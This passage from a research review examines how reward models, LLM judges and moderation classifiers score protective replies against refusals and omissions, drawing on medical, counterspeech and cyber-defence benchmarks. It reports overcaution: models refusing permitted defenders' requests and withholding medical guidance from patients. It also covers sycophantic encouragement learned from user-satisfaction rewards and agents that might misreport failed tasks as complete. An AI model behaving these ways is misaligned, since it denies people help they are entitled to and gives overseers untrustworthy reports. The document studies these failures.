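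Developers also cannot rely on a reward model's general safety score to predict how well it judges moral choices. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, the best at ranking safe replies above unsafe ones came fourth on ETHICS. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to be more accurate on the safety and moral tests. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, only the correlation with safety accuracy remained statistically significant.

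### Leanings inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a language model's value bias remains after developers turn it into a reward model. It covers ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma.

Their method scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary as an answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then checked where words from two lists compiled by psychologists ranked. One list contains words for agency (the pursuit of individual goals), such as "success" and "skills". The other contains words for communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends". To check that the rankings reflected values and not just how familiar the words were, they used 27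 prompts asking for the best thing and 27 asking for the worst.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", while the one built on Gemma gave them to variations of "Love".

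Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models assign to these words, both before and after chat tuning. They also expressed the difference between any two language models as a reward. If π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y after prompt x, the implied reward for turning the first model into the second is

$$r_{1 \to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

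where β sets the scale and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rare tokens can produce huge ratios that never affect what a model writes, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They compared every Gemma 2 model with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and in all 21 pairs "Freedom" scored above "Love" as the change that would turn Gemma into Llama. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference between the two families appeared again and proved durable.

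A preference for inaction could pass into reward models in the same way. Zheng and colleagues, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez, tested a popular reward model developed by Skywork. It is built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that most often answered "no" to both versions of OMIT's dilemmas, so it is a good candidate for a direct test. Training on preference comparisons might have removed the bias or strengthened it.

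The formula for implied rewards offers a related test that needs no separate reward model. Suppose that a pretrained model gives "stand by" and "step in" a probability of 0.5 each, and that chat tuning changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The implied reward for standing by is then higher by

$$\beta \left( \log \frac{0.8}{0.5} - \log \frac{0.2}{0.5} \right) \approx 1.39\,\beta$$

Researchers could average this difference over both versions of each scenario to remove preferences about the outcome. The result would describe chat tuning as a whole, not the reward model alone.

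The preferences for agency and communion alone do not predict how a reward model would score a rescue. Valuing relationships could favour either stopping a friend from doing something harmful or respecting the friend's decision. Single words also describe neither an act nor what would happen without it, and both matter here.

### Requests to refuse and requests to answer

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, show that the choice of training comparisons can strongly affect how a reward model rates refusals. Starting from the same six language models, they trained some reward models on the helpfulness comparisons in the public HH-RLHF dataset, some on its harmlessness comparisons and some on both. With three random seeds, this produced 54 reward models.

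Several of their tests have one half with unsafe requests, where a refusal should get the higher reward, and another with safe requests, where an answer should. XSTest, the best known, checks for exaggerated caution by including safe requests that sound dangerous. The table gives the average percentage of response pairs that the models ranked correctly.

| Test | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data | Both |
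|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should respond | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| Other safety pairs, should refuse | 97.4 | 8.3 | 84.0 |
| Other safety pairs, should respond | 11.6 | 91.7 | 57.8 |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |

The models trained on harmlessness alone ranked the answer above the refusal for only about 6% of the safe XSTest requests. They had learned to reward refusing almost regardless of the request, while the models trained on helpfulness had learned to reward answering. The models trained on both still failed to prefer the answer for about 36% of safe XSTest requests and to prefer the refusal for 58% of the requests in the dangerous set.

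The training objective explains how such a habit can form. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the model is penalized by

$$-\log \, \text{sigmoid}\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred reply scores three points higher and rises to 3.05 when it scores three points lower. If the refusal is preferred in nearly all the comparisons in a dataset, a model can keep its loss low by rewarding refusals in general. Only comparisons in which the other reply is preferred would correct this tendency.

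Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons behind this habit. They identified the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data and set their output to zero. In the harmlessness-trained models, accuracy on safe XSTest requests rose by 27 points, and accuracy on unsafe ones fell by 27. They conclude that these neurons support one goal while suppressing the other. But both scores moved towards the 50% expected from guessing, so the models may simply have become worse at telling replies apart.

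Their models are small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and far weaker than those that leading developers use. The safe requests are also a limited stand-in for emergencies, because refusing one is unhelpful but not necessarily harmful. The results show that a reward model can score refusals above good answers, which is a form of over-refusal in the scorer itself. They don't show whether it would still do so when the answer contains an urgent warning.

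### Rewards that punish caution

Other rewards have the opposite bias. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small language models with a reward that predicted how satisfied a user would be. Llama 3.1 8B stood in for real users. It read the conversation and a note about the user's wishes, for instance that the user wanted to drink and was looking for a justification. In two of the three settings, users asked for advice about harmful behaviour such as drug use, and in the third they discussed politics. Half the users were likely to reward short-sighted advice, and the others were more open to caution.

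The researchers then used a regression to find which features of a reply went with higher or lower reward. Phrases urging caution and plain refusals lowered the reward in all three settings. Referrals to a professional, such as a therapist, lowered it in both advice settings. In the paper's example of a failure, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot praises the idea and urges the user to go ahead.

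A referral or a warning in such a conversation is a protective intervention, so this reward penalizes protection. The penalty comes from asking what the user will like, not from a preference for inaction, since the same reward also penalizes refusals. The regression also did not compare warnings with silence. The main alternative to a warning in these conversations was encouragement, which would be a harm of commission.

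Safe behaviour could also earn reward. Asking the user questions raised it in both advice settings. When the chatbot acted as a life coach, larger models earned high rewards with less harmful encouragement than smaller ones. When it was a general-purpose chatbot, however, larger models learned to target approval-seeking users more. A reward that lowers the score for caution can therefore have quite different effects depending on the model and its assigned role.

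Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. A second language model agreed poorly with the one that supplied the rewards, and real users might react differently. In the life-coach setting, the measured features explained only a small part of the reward. The regression also covers only replies that the models happened to write, so it cannot show how the reward would change if researchers added a warning to a reply and changed nothing else.

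Fein and colleagues made a controlled change of this kind, but on factual and mathematical questions. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer and compared its reward with that of the same answer without it. A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models they tested scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

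This matters for warnings because an honest warning is often uncertain. Someone describing chest pain may need to hear that it could be a heart attack, even if it probably isn't. A reward model that penalizes hedging might score a confident reassurance higher than that warning, but this study did not include scores for medical or safety advice.

Fein and colleagues could largely correct the penalty for hedging without retraining. They subtracted a model's average internal activations on plain answers from its average on hedged ones, which gave a direction p representing hedging. Before the model computed a reward, they removed the part of its activation h that lay along that direction:

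$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

All five models then penalized hedging less, and their accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall significantly. The same technique did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. A penalty on warnings may therefore be easier to remove if it comes from their hesitant wording than if it comes from users not wanting to hear them.

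## Medical advice: harm from what is said and harm from what is left out

Most studies of refusals and warnings have no outside standard for what a good reply should contain, which makes it impossible to distinguish harmful omissions from sensible ones. Medicine comes closer to having one. Published guidelines set out what a clinician should do about a severe allergic reaction or sedative withdrawal, and researchers can check a reply against them step by step. Gringras built *IatroBench* on this idea, taking the name from "iatrogenic", the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

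### How IatroBench works

Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios and registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting the main data. The scenarios include emergencies in which minutes matter, mental-health crises, questions about medication, and requests from people who cannot or will not use formal care. Six of the scenarios are controls in which caution is the correct response. Six models answered every scenario ten times, giving 3,600 responses.

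The scenarios include 22 matched pairs, each presenting the same clinical problem once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's request for advice. If a model gives the doctor information that it withholds from the patient, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

Two language models scored the responses. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, used a short rubric to score all the responses for commission harm (0 to 3) and omission harm (0 to 4). Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same two scores and also worked through a checklist. Gringras had listed four to eight critical actions for each scenario, and Claude marked each one as done, partly done or missed. The checklist evaluation covers only 785 responses, 540 of them from a pilot run, so most of the 3,600 were scored only by the judge.

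### A plan for the doctor and a referral for the patient

In the alprazolam scenario, the patient also faces a six-week wait for a new psychiatrist. Claude Opus 4.6 referred the patient elsewhere but gave the psychiatrist a tapering plan. Its omission scores in the checklist evaluation averaged 2.0 for replies to the patient and 0.2 for replies to the psychiatrist.

The difference between doctor and patient was less clear in the other models. Gemini 3 Pro gave neither of them a plan. It advised the doctor against a ten-day taper and recommended a bridge prescription, a short supply to last until someone takes over the patient's care. DeepSeek V3.2 helped the doctor convert the dose to another drug and sent the patient to urgent care. Llama 4 Maverick scored about equally badly with both.

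Claude's scores show how much depends on the weight a scorer gives to omissions. Suppose that a scorer adds the two kinds of harm together:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{commission harm} + w \times \text{omission harm}$$

Two of the five tapering plans had a commission score of 1, so the average plan has a total of 0.4 + 0.2w. A refusal with nothing dangerous in it has a total of 2.0w. The plan therefore rates as less harmful only if w is above 0.4/1.8, or about 0.22. If the scorer ignores omissions, w is 0 and the refusal rates as less harmful. The judge gave all ten replies an omission score of 0, and with those scores the refusal would have the lower total for any w.

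This calculation depends on the disputable assumption that a plan would help the patient as much as it helps the psychiatrist. The US Food and Drug Administration and a joint guideline from several medical societies call for a taper suited to the individual patient. Neither endorses the ten-day schedule in the benchmark's reference answer, and Gringras acknowledges that no other clinician has settled whether that answer is adequate. Claude's replies suggested ways to get a bridge prescription. If that was mainly what the patient needed, the replies left out less than a score of 2.0 implies.

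### Scores for the six models

The table gives average scores from the checklist evaluation. The gap is the omission score for patients minus the omission score for doctors, so a positive gap means the advice to patients left out more.

| Model | Commission harm | Omission harm | Omission, patient asks | Omission, doctor asks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.15 | +0.38 |
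| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.77 | +0.37 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.78 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.85 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.61 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.45 | +0.65 |

GPT-5.2 looks like the safest model when judged on commission alone, but it has the second-highest omission score, largely because each of its blank replies counts as an omission score of 4. Without those replies, its omission average falls to 0.64, the lowest of the six. The two models that made the fewest harmful statements would then also have left out the least, so these results do not show that avoiding dangerous statements generally leads models to withhold help. Llama 4 accounts for more than half of the omission scores of 2 or higher, and it served doctors almost as badly as patients.

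The average gap is +0.38 when GPT-5.2 is excluded, as the registered plan required. When Gemini 3 Flash, which was not one of the tested models, scored the replies instead, the average gap was smaller, at +0.22. Most of that came from Llama 4, whose gap was +0.83. The other four models, including Claude at +0.06, averaged about +0.07. The finding that Claude treats patients and doctors most differently therefore depends on Claude's scores for its own replies.

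The marks for individual actions depend less on how severe a scorer considers an omission. Gringras decided in advance which critical actions would conflict with safety training. For example, giving a tapering plan conflicts with it, while warning that stopping suddenly is dangerous does not. Counting a partly completed action as half, the five models carried out 82.0% of the conflicting actions when a doctor asked and 68.9% when a patient asked, a drop of 13.1 percentage points. For the other actions, the drop was 1.7 points.

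| Model | Drop on colliding actions (points) | Drop on other actions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.1 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Large | 8.6 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.8 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.2 | 12.1 |

Claude gave patients less of both kinds of action. This may be because it writes fuller answers for doctors in general, not only because it withholds sensitive content from patients. The data come from only eight of the matched pairs, and if each pair counts as one observation, the difference between the two kinds of action is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The two versions of a question also differ in tone, pronouns and the kind of answer they invite, so the pairs do not isolate the effect of being a doctor.

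### Defensive medicine and the failed prediction

Gringras suggests that training may penalize harmful statements while often ignoring failures to help. A model that is unsure whether to answer would then do best to withhold the answer. Gringras compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors act to protect themselves from blame. In a 2005 survey by Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties said they practised it.

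The comparison with defensive medicine fits the incentives better than the behaviour. Doctors are more likely to be sued for not ordering a test than for ordering an unnecessary one, so defensive doctors often do too much, whereas developers who penalize only harmful statements give a model an incentive to do too little. Doctors can also protect themselves by avoiding risky patients, which is closer to what Claude did in the alprazolam scenario.

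If safety training causes the withholding, models with more safety training should have larger gaps. Gringras registered this prediction and ranked the models by safety training in advance, using public information. The prediction failed, with a rank correlation of 0.10 between safety training and the gap, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With five models, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant, so the result is also weak evidence against a relationship. A better test would change the training reward and measure both kinds of harm.

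### Why the judge gave omissions a zero

The judge gave an omission score of 0 to 86.6% of the responses in which the checklist evaluation found omission harm. Across the 767 responses that both scored, not counting blanks, the checklist evaluation averaged 1.06 and the judge averaged 0.15. The judge's score was higher only once. But most disagreements were by a single point, so the 86.6% includes many omissions that the checklist evaluation scored as slight.

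The two physicians who used the judge's rubric, without knowing which model had written each response, gave similar scores. Gringras, one of the two, matched the judge's omission scores exactly 69% of the time and matched the other physician's equally often. Both physicians and the judge gave a 0 to one of Claude's refusals in the alprazolam scenario.

Gringras blames the rubric's gating question, which caps the omission score at 1 for any reply that offers a concrete way forward. The cap explains why the judge seldom gave high scores, but not why it gave zeros, since a capped reply can still score 1. The judge may have given zeros because the rubric describes a 0 as a reply that offers a viable way forward, which is nearly the same condition that triggers the cap. Gringras recommends dropping the question and scoring replies by the critical actions they miss, as the checklist evaluation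 did.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. Using the short rubric, including its gating question, Claude Opus 4.6 gave omission scores that were on average 0.50 points higher than those of Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's were 0.31 points higher. The 0.91-point difference between the checklist evaluation and the judge therefore probably reflects differences in both rubric and model.

The physicians' scores also do not show that the checklist evaluation was right. On the seven responses that all the scorers graded, the checklist evaluation gave an average omission score of 1.43, while the physicians gave 0.14 and 0.00. The physicians used the rubric with the gating question, so their scores are low partly because of the cap. Gringras planned to compare the checklist evaluation with physicians' scores but did not do so.

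### Missing information leaves nothing to point at

Even without a gating question, a judge may struggle to notice what is missing, because an omission leaves no text to examine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clinical notes of the kind AI scribes write from recorded consultations. The researchers checked notes against the transcript, then made flawed copies, removing a fact from 293 and adding or altering one in 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

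Eight versions of a GPT-family judge scored the flawed copy of a note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing. Telling the judge to check for completeness helped only a little. The instruction made the judges that answered yes or no more likely to flag any note, whether or not it was accurate. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the accurate ones.

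Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the accurate notes. It missed omissions more often when the note mentioned the same fact somewhere else.

This offers a second explanation for the zeros in IatroBench. Both of its scorers received the same reference answer, but only the checklist evaluation required a verdict on each critical action. Fox and colleagues found that supplying a list of facts accounted for about a third of the improvement, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. The main judges in their study answered without extended reasoning, so they might do better with stronger settings. A Gemini judge that did reason caught more omissions but showed the same difference between missing and added content.

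Advice is harder to check than notes because no transcript defines what it should contain. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to identify incomplete answers to patients' questions. Their main measure was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Outside a condition in which the test was circular, this probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

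Better prompts mostly changed how often the judges called an answer incomplete. On one dataset, Llama 3.3 caught 68% of incomplete answers when given worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information, up from 27%. Its score for telling complete answers from incomplete ones did not improve (0.65 before, 0.64 after). On the other dataset, judges did no better than chance when they used checklists that a model had written after seeing similar questions. A checklist probably helps only if its writer knows what the answer should contain. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time.

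Other medical scorers do not measure omission separately. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five models to rate medical answers for seven kinds of harm, from privacy to misinformation. Incomplete clinical information is one item within the informational category. The model that wrote the answers left 151 of 3,000 blank, and the researchers excluded them. Excluding blank replies can change a benchmark's conclusions. In IatroBench, GPT-5.2's gap is −0.52 with its blank replies and +0.41 without them.

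### Scoring the decision to do nothing

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that treats inaction as a choice with its own consequences. The researchers based 100 cases on real questions that doctors, rather than patients, had sent to specialists at Stanford. They added ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. The latest version, from 2026, has 1,100 tasks across ten specialties.

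For each case, the benchmark lists possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action the doctor should take (rated 7 or higher) is an error of omission, and recommending one the doctor should avoid (rated 3 or lower) is an error of commission. Ratings at either end of the scale indicate the most severe harm, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

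Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

For comparison, the researchers scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It makes no errors of commission, but it omits every action the physicians considered necessary, so it could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every tested system did better. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline gives doing nothing a penalty of zero by definition, even though it can be the worst option in this setting.

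The benchmark's main score also gives credit for useful interventions. It combines precision, the share of a system's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommends. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose that a case has four appropriate actions, one severe to omit, one moderate and two mild, for a total weight of 34. A reply that recommends only the most important one has a precision of 100% and a recall of 24/34, or 71%. The final score is

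$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.71}{1 + 0.71} \approx 0.83$$

Recommending nothing gives a recall of zero and so earns no credit.

A language model also did the grading here, but it checked each reply against a list of specific actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Language-model judges can therefore detect omissions reasonably well when experts have already written down what to look for, but the experts must do this for every case.

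The high share of omissions depends partly on how the benchmark counts them. Wu and colleagues say their grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing if the reply implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may reasonably leave to the doctor. The general-purpose models did better when asked for a complete answer. The cases also came from doctors who were already seeking specialist advice, so they may require action more often than ordinary appointments do. The harm rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the reply exactly and did nothing else.

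Doctors also leave things out. In a randomized study with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to AI improved the physicians' treatment plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had given them.

### When referral is the right answer

Sending someone to a doctor is often good advice, and neither benchmark treats it as an error in itself. But in a simplified example from Wu and colleagues, sending a patient with an uncomplicated urinary infection to the emergency room counts as an error of commission.

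In IatroBench's six control scenarios, caution is the correct response. In one, a user asks for a specific insulin dose without giving the information needed to calculate it. In another, a user wants to identify a pill that could be counterfeit and contain fentanyl. Average commission harm in the controls was 0.45 and average omission harm was 1.15. Both were within the limits Gringras had registered, although omission harm slightly exceeded a separate target of 1.

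The control results are less reassuring than they look, because omission scores in the checklist evaluation were about as high where caution was right as they were elsewhere. The average across all 785 scores works out at about 1.13, almost the same as in the controls. The models may have been unhelpfully cautious, as Llama 4 often was when it declined without telling users what they needed to know to stay safe. Or almost any reply may score as missing something under this evaluation. The control scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

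There is also a good reason to give patients less detail than doctors. The same taper plan carries less risk when a psychiatrist manages it, because the psychiatrist can examine the patient, adjust the taper and respond to withdrawal symptoms. A difference between the answers to the two versions of a question is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and a scorer that always rewarded the more detailed answer could encourage people to treat themselves when they have a doctor to ask.

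Gringras replies that this defence assumes the patient will get the missing details from a clinician. In the scenarios, something prevents this, such as the patient's psychiatrist having retired or a long wait for an appointment. Patients who really face such obstacles may get no guidance if the model doesn't provide it. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens, because Gringras chose scenarios in which safety training and clinical need conflict. A policy of giving patients less detail can still require the most important safety information, such as Claude's warning to the alprazolam patient against stopping suddenly.

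## Counterspeech and cyber defence: protective text that resembles the harm

In medicine, a scorer can overlook an omission because the missing advice leaves no text to flag. Requests from cyber defenders and replies to hate speech are meant to protect people, but a scorer that relies on wording may flag them because they share much of their language with the harm they address.

### Using words and mentioning them

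People post counterspeech to oppose harmful speech, and it often repeats the claim it rejects. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, give the example of a post that calls feminism "a divisive force in society". The reply repeats the phrase to say that people come to believe this if they read only feminism's detractors. In philosophers' terms, the post uses the words and the reply mentions them. Across 1,826 pairs of posts and replies, the longest stretch of text shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

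A classifier can confuse use with mention if it gives too much weight to particular words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. In one experiment, they replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Inserting "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

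Relying on words also makes the services miss hateful text. On ToxiGen, a dataset in which much of the hate is implicit, they missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful texts. Words such as "lucky" and "health" made some of these texts look harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues also categorized a sample of the texts the services had wrongly flagged. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's errors. That share depends partly on how much counterspeech the datasets contained, so it does not show how often the services flag counterspeech.

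HateCheck, an earlier test suite by Röttger and colleagues, tests for such weaknesses directly. It tests classifiers on one kind of text at a time, including counterspeech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs, because a single accuracy figure can hide a failure on any of them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google's Perspective API had fewer problems on HateCheck than freely available models did, but it still had difficulty with these three kinds of text. These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Perspective is being phased out and that platforms are turning to language models that follow a written policy.

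### Scoring the post and the reply

To find out whether a classifier penalizes counterspeech more than hate, researchers have to score both with it. Gligorić and colleagues did this for hate speech and misinformation. Experts wrote the replies to hate, and the replies to misinformation came from social media and recruited participants. The table shows the percentage of texts each classifier flagged as harmful.

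| Task | Classifier | Harmful posts flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Perspective, insult score | 38.9 | 4.4 |
| Hate speech | Perspective, toxicity score | 63.3 | 20.0 |
| Hate speech | Perspective, identity attack score | 66.7 | 21.1 |
| Hate speech | ToxiGen HateBERT | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa hate speech | 73.3 | 17.8 |
| Hate speech | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 86.7 | 25.6 |
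| Hate speech | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.8 | 11.1 |
| Hate speech | GPT-4 | 80.0 | 8.9 |
| Misinformation | RoBERTa fake news | 94.9 | 97.9 |
| Misinformation | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 80.6 | 26.1 |
| Misinformation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.2 | 22.1 |
| Misinformation | GPT-4 | 92.0 | 10.2 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the classifier flagged the harmful posts far more often than the replies. ToxiGen HateBERT flagged both at about the same rate, and the fake news classifier flagged almost everything. Most of these classifiers therefore did not penalize the replies more than the harmful posts, although all are old by late 2026 standards.

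However, someone who sees a hateful post usually chooses between replying and staying silent, and a classifier never flags silence. On hate speech, GPT-4 flags 8.9% of interventions and 0% of omissions, so Δ, the difference between the two rates, is 8.9 percentage points. By this measure, any classifier that sometimes flags helpful replies penalizes protection, even if it flags hate much more often.

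The calculation assumes that replying does more good than staying silent. Gligorić and colleagues cite research in which counterspeech reduced online abuse, but they also warn that people direct it mainly at political opponents and can use it to harass them. A classifier may be right to flag such replies.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged as harmful 12.2% of replies that defended Jewish people and 1.2% of those that defended women. It also flagged 25.0% of replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.8% of those that did not. Replies with words such as "please", "vaccine" and "gene" were wrongly flagged more often, and replies with words such as "fake" and "lies" less often. A polite explanation of how a vaccine works may therefore be more likely to be flagged than a blunt denunciation.

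Confusion between use and mention probably explains some of these errors. The researchers separately asked GPT-4 whether each text used harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified on that question and 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. This association does not prove that one error causes the other, because some replies may be hard to classify in both tasks.

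More recent research also reports high scores for careful replies. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) tests the safety of its own computer-written replies to pro-Russian narratives. For comparison, it also scores 360 replies that trained staff of non-governmental organizations wrote in response to hate speech. One classifier gave these expert replies an average probability of 0.745 of being offensive, while another gave them average toxicity scores of only 0.06 to 0.08. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the first classifier would flag a reply with an average score.

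Kronfeld and colleagues think the first classifier was probably reacting to the hateful claims that the replies restate. But the classifier may give high scores to most political argument. It gave similar averages, from 0.69 to 0.77, to every group of replies in the study, and the researchers didn't use it to score the hateful posts or ordinary conversation. One of the two expert collections pairs each reply with the statement it answers, so other researchers could easily compare the classifier's scores for the two.

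### Requests from cyber defenders

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models respond when defenders ask for help. It uses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from someone with permission to do the work.

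The researchers tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. Refusal rates by task were 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to break into), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests about log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacks.

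| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With an offensive term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| The same prompts, rewritten without that statement | 13.7% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| With an offensive term and a statement of authorization | 50.0% |
| With an offensive term only | 28.7% |

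The models refused prompts with offensive terms 2.72 times as often as prompts without them. The comparison appears to split the whole dataset by whether a prompt contained a listed term, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. Prompts containing "exploit" probably also involve different tasks from those without it, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of the words.

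The percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained a listed term, and that these prompts account for about one in eight refusals, so most refusals must have had another trigger. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from different features of the prompts, and measured how often a prediction rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from offensive terms and statements of authorization scored only 0.572, while predictions from embeddings, which represent a prompt's overall meaning as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models react to a prompt's general similarity to harmful requests. If so, a defender who avoids a few suspicious words may still be refused.

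The result for authorization is better evidence of cause and effect. Removing statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) from the prompts that had them lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, with the tasks unchanged. The 50.0% figure for prompts with both an offensive term and a statement of authorization is much less reliable, because the other percentages imply only about ten such prompts.

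The study measured refusals by models, not scores from classifiers. A reward model that scores refusals above useful answers could produce this behaviour, but so could other parts of training. The software that detected refusals also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Because the dataset contains no requests from attackers, it cannot show whether the models treated defenders worse than attackers.

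A refusal may matter more when the defender is an AI agent. A person can rephrase a request or do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent might fail unnoticed and report the task as complete, leaving the system exposed. An agent's standing instructions are also likely to say that it has authorization, which could make refusals more frequent. They did not test this with agents.

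### The case for suspicion

An attacker can falsely claim to be authorized. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training on more than 60 ways of disguising a harmful request, including claimed authorization. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

A simple calculation shows when suspicion would be reasonable. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask about a technique are attackers, and that half of the attackers claim to have authorization. Defenders have less reason to mention it, so suppose that only 5% of them do, roughly the share in the competition data. The probability that someone who claims authorization is an attacker is then

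$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.09$$

The claim raises the probability from 1% to about 9%. Most people who make it are still honest, but a scorer would be right to treat it as a warning sign. If attackers and defenders made the claim equally often, it would carry no information and the scorer should ignore it. The competition data cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because all the prompts came from defenders.

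Useful answers also create a risk. An explanation of how malicious software stays on a computer can help one person remove it and another write it, and a scorer given only the text cannot distinguish the two uses. This is a stronger reason for caution than an alarming word, since it would remain even if the scorer interpreted every sentence correctly.

Campbell and colleagues reply that refusals mainly burden defenders, because attackers can switch to models without safeguards. Refusing protects few people if those models are nearly as capable as the restricted one, but if they are much weaker, it may deny attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere, which may justify withholding some help from defenders.

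### Training on matched pairs

One remedy is to train on matched pairs of requests that share alarming words but differ in intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides harmful requests into narrow types and pairs each with a harmless counterpart. For arson, both kinds of request use terms such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", but the harmless one concerns fire investigation.

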